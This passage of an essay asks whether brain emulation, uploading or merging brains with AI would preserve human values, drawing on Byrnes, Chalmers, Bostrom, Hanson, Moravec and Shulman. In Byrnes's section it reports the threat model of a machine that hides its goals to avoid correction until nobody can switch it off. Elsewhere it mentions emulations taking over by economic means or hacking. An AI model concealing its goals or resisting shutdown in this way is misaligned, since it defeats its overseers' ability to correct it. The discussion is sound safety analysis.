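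On Yudkowsky's view that a near miss can lose almost everything of value, a machine with 80 percent of human social behaviour would not be reassuring, because the missing fifth might include the reluctance to harm strangers rather than just something minor like table manners.

### What a copied childhood would require

Upbringing becomes important again once a machine has suitable drives. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), Jilk and colleagues propose giving a machine human social instincts and then raising it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks this is much more sensible than raising a machine without those instincts and would probably work as a form of education, but he sees practical problems.

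The first is speed. Computer chips operate about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if the machine were ten thousand times worse than the brain at parallel processing, it could run a thousand times faster than a person and go through twenty years of experience in about a week. But human parents can't speed up, so if the training includes 5,000 hours of conversation with them, the conversation alone takes thirty weeks, and the engineers may have to repeat the whole process many times. A rival who trains a machine without human parents will finish far sooner. Letting copies of the machine talk to different people at once would recover some of the lost time.

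Byrnes suggests that the machine could instead learn mostly by watching people, perhaps in videos, which the engineers can play at any speed. They could mark which characters deserve admiration, so that the machine would pick up those characters' values. Parents can't control whom a teenager admires in this way. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the method would work.

The other problem is that a brain-like machine would keep learning after its makers released it, as grown children do when they move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. Its adult behaviour would depend heavily on its drives and on what the world rewards. Byrnes thinks early training could still matter. People from very different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and a machine might take irreversible actions, or rewrite its own desires, before adult experience had corrected a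 bad start.

Competition could also undo the work. Byrnes expects pressure to replace generous machines with ruthless ones, which may win more business. A firm that wants an obedient and tireless researcher has little commercial reason to give it compassion for strangers. Engineers could in principle copy the drives, but they would have to do it deliberately and keep doing it while their rivals did not, which is much less than Kurzweil promised.

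### Chalmers's case for human-based AI

Copying a whole person avoids the problem of choosing drives, because the copy already has them all. This is part of the appeal of what Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls "human-based AI", meaning machines that are either emulations or extensions of human beings. Neuromorphic AI is neither, so his argument would not apply to it.

Chalmers expects human-based systems to have the same basic values as the people they come from. Those values are imperfect, since people often want things they would prefer not to want, but we understand these imperfections well. He also sees a selfish advantage, because if an emulation of you is still you, you might survive into a world of superintelligent machines by becoming one.

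Chalmers cautions that an emulation might care more about emulations than about people with bodies, just because it wants to preserve itself. Differences in values could grow if designers made many copies of one person or altered a copy's values after setting it up. He also separates our interests from what would be morally best. He thinks the moral argument could favour either extending human beings or creating an objectively better species.

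Chalmers's most practical doubt concerns timing. He thinks other AI research may well succeed before emulation does, and he considers it unrealistic to deter all of it. That doubt has become stronger, since emulation is decades away by most estimates. He did not expect other methods to succeed quickly, though, and would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

Starting with human values also doesn't guarantee that they will last as machines build better machines. Chalmers suggests that in an emergency, a system might have to create a powerful successor immediately to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. Even a small omission could be disastrous. If the successor valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run.

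Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values, but Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others. Chalmers leaves open the more hopeful possibility that Kant was right, in which case a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject bad values that its makers gave it. It might equally reject good values that it judged irrational, which would make its predecessors' human origins less important. Yudkowsky's argument that a machine has no motive to adopt our values assumes that Hume was right, as does most of the worry about alien AI.

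### Usable parts before a whole person

Research on brain emulation might never produce a copy of a person. As Sandberg and Bostrom noted in their roadmap, a team that knew how the cortex learns could build a learning machine long before it could copy anyone. The team could give that machine whatever goals its sponsors wanted. People who funded the research to get a machine with human values could then end up helping to create one without them.

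In 2014 Bostrom wrote that a crude brain emulation, with a distorted and only partly human mind, would probably come before a faithful one. He thought the research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier.

Byrnes's division of the brain suggests why researchers might reverse-engineer the learning machinery before the drives. If the cortex uses roughly the same method everywhere, scientists can study one patch and apply the result widely. The drives are more like a long list of separate mechanisms, in small groups of cells that are hard to reach. Learning machinery is also worth a great deal of money by itself, unlike a working model of human compassion.

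Unlike a supply of transistors, a brain is already arranged into a mind, and some of its subsystems are simple enough to copy before anyone understands the whole. This is a reply to the sceptic's objection that knowing how neurons work is a long way from knowing how to build a mind, just as an engineer who understands transistors can't necessarily write an intelligent program.

By late 2026 the spillover had not happened on any important scale, and emulation research had contributed little to the danger. The worry could still prove right, because nobody has yet used a cortex's wiring to work out how it learns.

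### Salamon and Shulman on emulation first

The worry about neuromorphic AI is harder to act on because emulation might also have considerable benefits, as Salamon and Shulman thought. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on their joint work, Salamon asks whether emulations would make the later arrival of AI safer.

Salamon first argues that the world would not stop at emulation. If human researchers can design a powerful AI, emulated researchers running on fast computers can design one sooner. They could also copy the most successful among them and restart any of them from a moment of peak productivity. Groups of identical copies might take over by economic means or by hacking. In a competitive world, emulated workers might remove the parts of their minds that didn't help them do their jobs, and human values could disappear as a result. A world with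 emulations would therefore eventually turn into something else, and Salamon asks whether that would be better than what our own world would become without them.

She thinks it probably would. Suppose that one country is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it gets emulations first and runs them a thousand times faster than people, its researchers could use those four years to do four thousand years of thinking about how to make AI safe. Computers would also seem to improve more slowly to minds that sped up with them, so they could more easily keep up with the AI programs they were testing.

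In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, a 2011 conference abstract, Salamon adds that we already know a lot about human psychology, so people could choose suitable candidates for emulation and design institutions for them in advance. Many fast copies could then watch over later machines less like us. Because each unit of computing power would provide much more thinking, researchers might also rely more on understanding and less on brute force.

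To get four thousand years of safety research, the leaders would have to keep their lead, prevent anyone from stealing the emulations, and choose not to use the time to build a powerful AI and win outright. Emulated researchers who wanted to build such an AI would have the same four thousand years to do it.

Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs computing power, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and she pointed out that all three also speed up brain-like AI. Extra money for neuroscience might help brain-like AI more than emulation.

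### What the workshops concluded

Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 Singularity Summit workshop, the vast majority of participants believed brain emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI.

Two years later, the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the risks of AI, held a two-day workshop after its 2011 summit. The participants' collective best guess was that humanity should *not* speed up the technologies needed for emulation. Their main reason was that progress on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. They also thought that neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation.

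The two results are compatible, because speeding up a safer route may still be a bad idea. Both came from people who had chosen to attend events about the Singularity, so they reflect the beliefs of a small and unusually worried community. The workshop's own report described the design of the 2011 exercise as flawed.

The 2011 group put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 percent if ordinary AI, not based on the brain, came first. That pessimism gave them a strong reason to look for another way, but they still advised against pushing for emulation. The institute's researchers accepted that the advice to go slowly also applied to ordinary AI research.

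### Bostrom's two transitions

Bostrom returned to the question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He saw some advantages in emulation, since we might be better able to understand how emulations would perform than how an AI would, they might inherit human motives, and the change might come more slowly. But humanity would then face two dangerous transitions, first to a world with emulations and later to one with a more powerful AI, whereas it would face only one if AI came first.

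Some invented numbers show what this does to the total. Suppose that the arrival of AI, with no emulations to help, has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Emulations would halve that danger to 15 percent, but their own arrival has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The calculation has three steps:

1. The chance of getting safely through the arrival of emulations is 80 percent.
2. The chance of then getting safely through the arrival of AI is 85 percent.
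3. The chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so the total risk is 32 percent.

Emulation makes AI twice as safe here and still leaves humanity slightly worse off than the 30 percent risk from AI alone. The result is sensitive to the starting numbers, as these variations show:

| Assumption | Risk at emulation | Risk at later AI | Total risk with emulation first | Risk with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
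| Starting case | 20% | 15% | 32% | 30% |
| Emulation is safer | 10% | 15% | 23.5% | 30% |
| Emulations help less with AI | 20% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| AI is very dangerous | 20% | 30% | 44% | 60% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 5% | 24% | 10% |

If the other two numbers in the starting case stay the same, emulation is the safer path only when its own risk is below about 17.6 percent. Nobody can estimate such a risk precisely enough to know whether it is below that threshold. The last two rows are more informative because they show that halving the danger from AI, as emulations do in both, helps far more when the danger is large. Bostrom likewise concluded that the emulation-first path should attract only people who are quite pessimistic about our ability to handle AI directly.

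By this arithmetic, participants in the 2011 workshop should have welcomed emulation. If everything other than a good outcome counts as a catastrophe, they put the risk from AI alone at 86 percent. If emulations reduced this only to 70 percent and carried a 20 percent risk of their own, the total risk would be 76 percent, which is still lower.

The table leaves out the possibility that a push for emulation produces neuromorphic AI instead. In the row where emulation is safer, the total risk is 23.5 percent. If neuromorphic AI carried a risk of 40 percent and the push produced it half the time, the average risk would be 31.75 percent, higher than with AI alone. The push would lose its advantage once the chance of ending up with neuromorphic AI exceeded about 39 percent.

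Bostrom rated neuromorphic AI as more dangerous, on average, than AI that people design from the ground up, because engineers can put together pieces of the brain and get a working machine they do not understand deeply. That is also true of emulation, but an emulation would have human motives by default, while a neuromorphic machine would have arbitrary goals.

Bostrom's case for promoting emulation also depended on emulation and AI being likely to arrive at about the same time, since otherwise promoting emulation would not change which came first. It was reasonable to be unsure about that in 2014. It is much harder to believe in late 2026, and the choice between the two paths now matters mainly if governments hold back AI for decades.

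### Neuroscience for AI safety since 2024

Some researchers still hope that studying the brain can make AI safer, even if a complete emulation comes too late. The Foresight Institute, which promotes research on emerging technologies, held a workshop on emulation in 2024. Its *2024 WBE Workshop report* includes a part on ways to align AGI, which means giving it the goals its makers intend. The institute's *Advancing Safe AI* argues that emulation could make alignment possible by improving our understanding of human nature.

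Better knowledge of human nature would help people decide what to ask of a machine. The ticket-selling machine, though, understood people very well and was still indifferent to them. Building an emulation might not even improve people's knowledge of human nature, if Hanson was right that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it.

Byrnes proposes a more specific programme, in which neuroscientists would work out how the human hypothalamus and brainstem produce social instincts. In 2025 he published new hypotheses about these instincts and called for a field of "reward function design". He argues that researchers in reinforcement learning have put great effort into machines that maximise a reward and very little into what the reward should be. They have a few ideas, such as rewarding curiosity or inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, and he would like dozens more. He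 thinks the field lacks even the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts work.

This programme partly avoids the worry about usable parts. Discovering how the hypothalamus makes us care about a friend adds little to what a machine can do, whereas discovering how the cortex learns may add a great deal. Funders who want a brain-like machine to have human values would therefore do better to support research on the drives than to speed up neuroscience in general.

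Byrnes doubts that engineers could correct a bad set of drives after seeing how the machine behaves. They do this now by switching off a misbehaving program, changing its reward and training it again. But a machine that plans well enough would foresee that correction would interfere with its goals. It might hide what it wanted until nobody could switch it off, so the method would seem to work until it failed badly.

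He also warns against relying on tools that let researchers inspect what a machine has learned. A brain-like machine would have millions of unlabelled concepts and would keep changing them as it ran. A company that paused its machine to examine each change would fall behind one that didn't. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AI is between 5 and 25 years away, though he jokes about how little he trusts the figure. He says nobody yet knows what reward function to give such a machine.

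## Uploading: whether a copied mind keeps its values

A complete copy of Clara, the violinist, would include whatever makes her care about her friends. This is the best reason to expect human values in an upload, but it applies only to the moment when the upload starts running. Uploads can then edit their own minds, and they or their owners can make millions of copies. Either could produce a population of uploads that want very different things from the people they were copied from.

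### Moravec's operation

In 1978 Moravec imagined a surgeon who replaced a brain in small clumps of neurons. In the fuller version of 1989, Moravec has a robot surgeon work inwards layer by layer. The patient stays awake beside a computer that is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program yet. Each layer takes five steps:

1. *Scan.* The surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. Magnetic resonance measurements produce a chemical map of the first few millimetres, and antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons.
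2. *Model.* From these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built, the surgeon writes a program that behaves like the top layer.
3. *Compare.* The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue. A screen highlights any difference between their outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the match is nearly perfect.
4. *Test.* The patient presses a button, and electrodes in the hand override the nearby neurons with the program's signals. Releasing the button lets the tissue take over again. The patient goes back and forth until satisfied that there is no difference.
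5. *Replace.* The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue, and lowers the hand a fraction of a millimetre to start on the next layer.

Eventually the skull is empty and the surgeon's hand rests deep in the brainstem. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient wakes in a new body, in the style and colour they chose.

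The screen and the button would catch a program that sends the wrong signals during the operation, but they test it for only seconds or minutes, and only on the signals that occur in that time. What people care about shows over years. Clara would notice at once if music sounded wrong, but not if her simulated neurons learned slightly differently from real ones, in a way that would make her lose interest in her friends within five years. To rule that out, the surgeon would have to know how the tissue changes with experience as well as how it fires.

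Inborn drives are especially hard to test this way. Byrnes places them mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which respond to hormones and organs that Moravec's patient leaves behind. The surgeon also reaches these regions late, when the mind judging the result is already mostly simulated. With each press of the button, the patient compares the brain only with how it was a moment earlier. Nobody compares the finished upload with the original person, so small differences could add up over hundreds of layers.

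In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expects that most of the early, not-quite-good-enough models will go mad or attempt suicide because they get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions. Engineers would see those failures, but they could more easily miss an upload that works hard, remembers everything and cares a little less about other people than the original person did. An employer would have no commercial reason to look for that fault.

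### Whether the upload is the same person

Moravec assumes the patient survives uploading. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes two doubts about this. The upload might not be conscious, or it might be conscious but be a different person.

Chalmers disagrees with philosophers who think only living things can be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain bit by bit with electronic parts that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness faded along the way, the person might lose all experience of colour while insisting nothing had happened. Chalmers finds this implausible, and he thinks it even less likely that consciousness would vanish when one last neuron was replaced. He concludes that consciousness probably lasts throughout.

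Chalmers is less sure about identity. Suppose a machine copies Dave without harming him. The living Dave keeps his house and friends, and the digital one seems to be only a copy. Killing the living Dave would not obviously turn the copy into the real one. Now suppose doctors replace 1 percent of Dave's brain every month. No single replacement seems to kill him, yet after a hundred months he is entirely electronic. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people can survive uploading, and is reasonably confident that they can if it happens gradually. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of the 931 who took part, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent that the person dies.

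This dispute matters enormously to the patient, but resolving it wouldn't tell us what the upload will want. A digital twin could share all of Dave's values without being Dave, and a person might survive but lose their values. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that someone persists even if engineers overhaul their mind one component at a time until it works on wholly different principles, as long as each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. Moravec expects uploads to go through such an overhaul.

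### What the upload changes first

In Moravec's story, the new upload turns up its computer's speed control and thinks a thousand times faster, which gives it time to read a book of etiquette during an awkward pause in conversation. It would soon be bored. Moravec describes boredom as a mechanism that stops people wasting time on unprofitable activities, and says one of the first things an upload will want to do is slow its onset "beyond the range found today in even the most extreme intellectuals". It will then need more short-term memory for its longer trains of thought, and more long-term memory because a month now feels like most of a century.

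In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky's first example of a worthless future came from a mind that lacked only boredom. Moravec's upload weakens its boredom rather than removing it, and has a sensible reason to do so. But there is no obvious point at which it should stop, and as it becomes harder to bore, it becomes less able to judge whether its life is monotonous.

Uploads can also merge memories, first with their own copies and then with other people. No upload can hold all of civilisation's knowledge, so each must choose what to carry, and other people's skills will often be better than its own. Moravec calls the incentive to substitute those skills for one's own "overwhelming" and expects that people will eventually remember mostly other people's experiences. He would also add the memories of dolphins, elephants and whales, including their "motivations". He compares this merging to the way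 people already pick up skills and attitudes from one another. However, someone who learns mathematics from a colleague keeps their own character, whereas an upload that installs part of the colleague's mind might also get some of the colleague's priorities.

### Becoming an AI in instalments

These changes are optional in the 1989 article, but *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes a world in which they are no longer optional. Robots have spread through space and converted most of the matter they occupy into computers, which uploads share with AIs at least as clever as they are. Everyone has to sell their work to pay for memory and computing time, and those who earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

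Uploads do badly in this market because a human mind needs a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane. Moravec notes that people who float in a dark, silent tank begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He estimates that a human mind takes up less than 10^15 bits, and that the body and surroundings take a thousand times as much, or about 10^18. An AI can do without them, just as a chess program can work with positions and moves without representing wooden pieces. If rent depended on memory alone, an upload might pay a thousand times as much as an AI of equal ability. It would also have to translate everything it dealt with into familiar objects, perhaps seeing its accounts as piles of gold coins.

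An upload can cut these costs in stages. It first replaces its body simulation, and the parts of its mind that interpret the senses, with simpler programs that supply only the details it would have noticed. It still seems to see colours and faces, but it remains at a disadvantage, so it buys programs from the AIs to replace some of its innermost mental processes, and later replaces more of them. The resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Moravec allows that a few humans may find a niche making human-flavoured art.

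Each purchase of an AI component is voluntary and looks sensible to the mind making it. On Chalmers's view, the original person might even survive the whole series. Yet the result would be an alien AI that began as a person, assembled from these components and with whatever goals helped it earn a living.

Moravec (1988) had already argued in *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction* that an immortal being can't survive unchanged, because its competitors keep improving and it has to change in directions it did not choose. He therefore thinks "it makes no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with uploads, since the results should be indistinguishable in the long run. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Moravec article available*, Hanson (2000) quoted this passage as one he especially liked.

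If Moravec is right, uploading only delays the arrival of an alien successor. He probably overstates the case, because competition doesn't erase all traces of ancestry. Dolphins evolved a shark-like shape, but they still breathe air and nurse their young. However, the traces that survive in an upload may not be the ones people care about, since kindness could disappear while some quirk of human memory persisted.

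### How copying changes a population

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, competition from AIs puts pressure on the uploads. Any future uploads will probably face such competition, since AI is well ahead of brain emulation. But Hanson's 1994 essay shows that values could shift even without human-level AI or any way to edit a mind.

His example is a contract lawyer who is an upload. She agrees to be copied if the copy can earn enough for its life to be worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its computer. She keeps agreeing until there are so many lawyers that wages fall to her minimum. Suppose that ninety-nine such lawyers want at least $50,000 a year and the hundredth is content with $10,000. The ninety-nine stop copying themselves when the wage falls to $50,000, but the hundredth continues. The wage ends up near $10,000, and most lawyers are now copies of one unusually undemanding person,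 even though none of the original hundred has changed their mind about anything.

Hanson thinks that human values evolved in a similar way but that the process is now too slow to matter. Children take many years to grow up and don't always share their parents' values, and society changes faster than selection can act. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century but are still a tiny minority. A copy of an uploaded lawyer, by contrast, can start work immediately and has exactly the same values as the original. Accurate copying makes uploading look like a safe way to preserve values, but it also makes selection among uploads more efficient.

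Investors would speed this up by lending to uploads with the most extreme and pliable values, who are most likely to repay. Hanson adds that somebody might use torture or the equivalent of drugs to change an upload's values, restarting it from the same saved state after each attempt. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a family of copies the best long-term return on its money. Uploads that are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, as would those that copy recklessly and go broke. Pleasures that don't make an upload more productive would disappear as "frills". Uploads with recent backups would come to see being switched off as no worse than forgetting a drunken party. Hanson thinks the wish for children may be the hardest value to change, but raising a child would be a bad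 investment when copying a trained adult costs so much less.

Even a small advantage is enough to turn a minority of copies into the majority. Suppose 99 percent of Clara's copies spend one evening a week playing music with friends. The other 1 percent have lost the wish to play and use the evening to earn money for more copies, so the ratio of their numbers to the first group's grows by 10 percent each period. That ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches about 117 to 99 after 50 periods, when the copies that no longer play make up 54 percent of the population.

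| Periods | Share that no longer plays with friends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 75 | 93% |
| 100 | 99% |

If the variant starts as one copy in a million, it reaches half the population after about 145 periods. With an advantage of 1 percent, a variant that starts at 1 percent of the population takes about 460 periods. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimates that typical uploads would think about a thousand times faster than people and that their economy would double every month. If a period is one month, 50 periods last a little over four years for people, but the uploads would experience them as more than 4,000 years.

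The example assumes that the evening of music earns nothing. If it made Clara a better worker, selection would preserve it. Loyalty, curiosity and a sense of humour might all survive, but only for as long as they are profitable.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of uploads, which he calls "ems". He expects their lives to differ from ours as much as ours do from those of farmers and foragers, and the book's summary says that ems "reject many of the values we hold dear". This seems to conflict with *When Simulations Replace Reality*, where he told the science journalist Horgan that ems have mostly the same range of desires as humans because they inherit evolution's "spaghetti code". Both can be true, because Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive people. These copies would all fall inside the small human dot on Yudkowsky's map of possible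 minds, but would fill only one corner of it.

Hanson expects this stage to end when people learn to build AI or to modify minds substantially. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers the possibility that uploads might then hand over one mental task after another to specialised modules that do the work better, until no complete minds are left and perhaps no consciousness. Alternatively, the minds might stay conscious but give up everything except work. He suggests that art, humour and play may have evolved partly because they advertised fitness to other people. If uploads could prove their abilities more efficiently, those who still spent time on such things would lose out to those who didn't.

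### Copies that die for one another

Selection could also act on groups of copies. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. For each short task, the group starts a copy of a worker saved at peak concentration, then deletes the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape deletion, so they couldn't compete.

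This makes the dispute about personal identity matter in practice. An upload will accept deletion if it believes it survives through its other copies, but not if it believes deletion is death. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of computing, the belief in survival through copies spreads because it is profitable, whether or not it is true.

War could have the same effect. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival by striking first, but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Self-interested people would regard this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat it like an ordinary day's deletions and make new copies once it had captured enough hardware. The argument does not require the copies to have once been human. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), presented at an Oxford seminar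 that January, applied it to any intelligent software that its owners could copy.

The same technique can also preserve values. If a group deletes each copy after a short time and starts again from the saved original, no copy lives long enough for its values to drift. A million police officers could all have the character that one person had when the original was saved.

Hanson doubts that superorganisms would get very large. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that animals and human organisations achieve strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. Copies that keep returning to a saved state also can't build on what they learn in different jobs, and those lessons may be hard to combine in one mind. He thinks uploads could get most of the benefits from property, contracts and trade. A copy could agree before it exists that its life will end when it can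 no longer pay for itself. If he is right about resets, a group of uploads would have to choose between keeping its values fixed and keeping up with groups that learn.

### Holding on to human values

Shulman advises selecting the first emulations carefully, testing them and cultivating benevolent characters. Testers could do far more than Moravec's surgeon does with the button. Because an upload can run so fast, they could put it through decades of staged temptations before letting anyone copy it. They could not compare it with how the original person would have lived through those decades, but they could reject an upload that became cruel.

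Careful selection controls the population's starting mix but not how it grows. In the example with Clara, reducing the unwanted variant from one copy in a hundred to one in a million delays the point at which it becomes the majority by about 97 periods. The delay is useful if people use the time to change the rules.

Those rules would have to remove the variant's advantage. A charge that reduced its growth by about 9 percent each period would cancel a 10 percent lead, since 1.1 × 0.91 is roughly 1. But the authorities would have to know which copies to charge, and uploads would have good reason to hide what they had edited out. Hanson argues that a ban on uploading or copying would only postpone the change, because some other country would go ahead or people would do it secretly. Meanwhile computers would get cheaper, so the eventual change would be more sudden. He prefers to tax uploads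 and copies, but he proposes the tax to compensate people who lose their wages, not to preserve anyone's values.

Bostrom thought that under some conditions only worldwide coordination could prevent the bad outcomes. Shulman describes how emulations might provide it. Rival powers could form joint inspection teams from copies of each side's trusted officers and regularly reset them to their saved states, so that nobody could subvert them or use what they had learned for an attack. He admits that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". They would protect the values of whoever set up the system, which helps only if those values were good and it was right to stop them from changing.

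In the 1994 essay, Hanson questions whether people need to stop the change, arguing that biological humans could live safely beside uploads with strange values. He points out that short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, partly because they would then have to wonder which group was next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. He would therefore let uploads live, work and trade under the same institutions as everyone else. People who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer, although their descendants would be a shrinking part of the world. This depends on uploads continuing to respect the property of people who think a thousand times more slowly and no longer do useful work.

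Hanson also regards such change as normal. Our ancestors would find us strange, and he says we should expect to find our descendants equally strange. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed and counts uploads as our descendants, whereas Caplan counts only biological humans. Caplan also asked Hanson to score possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), and published the answers there. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which people never develop AI or uploads and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to a future that reaches the age of uploads, and 4.9 to the same future if biological humans go extinct a year later. He added that his personal values had no bearing on the quality of his book.

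Hanson, like Moravec when he welcomes his mind children, judges that the loss would be tolerable. That judgement is no reason to expect human values to last. It is easier to accept than Moravec's, because Hanson's uploads are at least copies of people and still have human desires. It would be much harder to accept for the bodiless minds of *Pigs in Cyberspace*.

Hanson has since become more worried about how living people change their values. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he agrees that we are right to be cautious about changing things that much else depends on. He says our most basic values are the clearest case, but people change their views on work, family and death "with abandon". Uploads could change their values much faster, which would leave them less time to discover which of the old values they had needed.

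## Joining brains to AI, and what share of the merged mind stays human

Merger avoids the need to check a copy of a brain against the original. Clara, the violinist, keeps her own brain, with her memories and her affection for her friends, and engineers connect an AI to it. The doubts concern the AI part, which in Kurzweil's forecasts becomes far larger than the biological part.

He expects the change to come in this order:

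1. *Nanobots in the brain.* The blood-cell-sized robots that Kurzweil wanted as brain scanners could also send signals to neurons, so that people would see or feel things that had not come through their eyes or skin.
2. *A neocortex in the cloud.* In the 2030s, the robots connect a person's neocortex to extra layers of "virtual neurons" that run on distant computers. The person thinks with both.
3. *Mostly nonbiological intelligence.* The machine part keeps growing while the brain stays the same size. By about 2045, Kurzweil expects, people will have millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He calls this event the Singularity.

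Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029, so by his timeline human-level AI will exist for some years before anyone can merge with it.

### "Because it will be us"

In the eighth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil discusses the danger Yudkowsky had been warning about. He accepts that nobody could recall an AI that had begun to improve itself, and that there is "no absolute protection" against one. But he expects AI to come from many separate projects and to spread through everything people use and into their bodies and brains. He concludes that it "will reflect our values because it will be us."

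Something can be part of a person without sharing that person's values. A pacemaker has no values, and an addiction can work against almost everything an addict cares about. Kurzweil's conclusion follows only if the person's wishes direct what the added AI does, and he doesn't explain how they would. He relies partly on the market, where people will accept or reject each small step. He thinks this gives technology its best chance of embodying widely shared values. But customers who would refuse an implant that made them miserable might still accept one that made them richer and slightly less kind.

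Later in the chapter, Kurzweil is more cautious. He recommends encouraging liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now, so that the machines embedded in it will reflect them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes, and he admits the strategy isn't foolproof. He sees no purely technical safeguard, because a greater intelligence will always get around measures devised by a lesser one. This principle is awkward for his own plan, in which the machine part of each mind ends up a million times more powerful than the brain.

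### Reading, writing and translating

A brain link has to record enough neurons to work out what the person is thinking, and stimulate neurons so that the AI's results reach the person as thoughts or perceptions. It also has to translate between the brain's patterns of activity and the AI's representations of the same things.

Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that translation is especially hard because brains have no standard format. Each brain develops its own patterns for complicated ideas, so the activity that means "violin" in Clara's head would mean nothing in someone else's. Engineers couldn't design one translator that works for everybody. Kurzweil could reply that regions of the same brain also have to interpret one another's signals, and that they become able to by developing together. A brain and its virtual layers might learn a shared code in the same way, but that could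 take years.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Jiang (2026) explains why better hardware might not solve the problem. More electrodes pick up more signals, which software can use to distinguish more brain states. But a detectable state isn't necessarily something the person means to express. A word may be active in Clara's language areas because she is about to say it, has just read it, or is trying not to say it. A link that sent all such words to an AI would pass on much that she had never decided to express. She would have to select and confirm what she meant, which she can only do at her own speed.

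Writing a skill into the brain faces a different obstacle. Jiang considers copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's cortex into another person's. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscle control, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes. A physical skill depends on all of these working together, so it can't simply be transferred like a file. Stimulation might still help people learn faster. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether a link could write purely factual knowledge, which would matter more for Kurzweil's plan than piano technique.

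### The slow part of the system

Even if all this worked, Bostrom doubts that a healthy person would gain much. Brain surgery can cause infections and bleeding, and electrodes can move out of place. A paralysed patient may accept those risks, but somebody who only wants to look things up can use a screen, because the eye already transmits nearly 10 million bits a second and the visual cortex interprets them. The slow step is extracting meaning from the data, which a faster connection wouldn't speed up.

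Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how slow it is. They measured human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. For a typist, the calculation has three steps:

1. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second.
2. At 5 characters per word, that makes 10 characters a second.
3. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

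They ignored how hard the typist hits each key, because it doesn't change the text. Other activities gave similar results:

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking at 160 words a minute | About 13 bits | 1 second | 13 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a string of 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |
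| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 18 |

The Rubik's cube is the most useful example because it separates looking from moving. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or about 2^65, so the player takes in about 65 bits before putting on the blindfold. Inspection was not much faster than typing, so slow fingers are probably not the problem.

A person's senses take in far more information than reaches conscious awareness. Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. They put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience review, puts it at only about 1 million, and cites estimates of 100 bits a second or less for conscious awareness. Even with the review's lower figure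 for the nerve and 100 bits a second for awareness, the eye sends the brain ten thousand times more information than we are conscious of.

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 because he believes the body is the bottleneck. He says fingers are "just too slow" and that a high-bandwidth link would let people live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just use a telephone instead. They believe people overestimate the speed of their own thinking because a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do them all at once.

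### How far the estimate can be trusted

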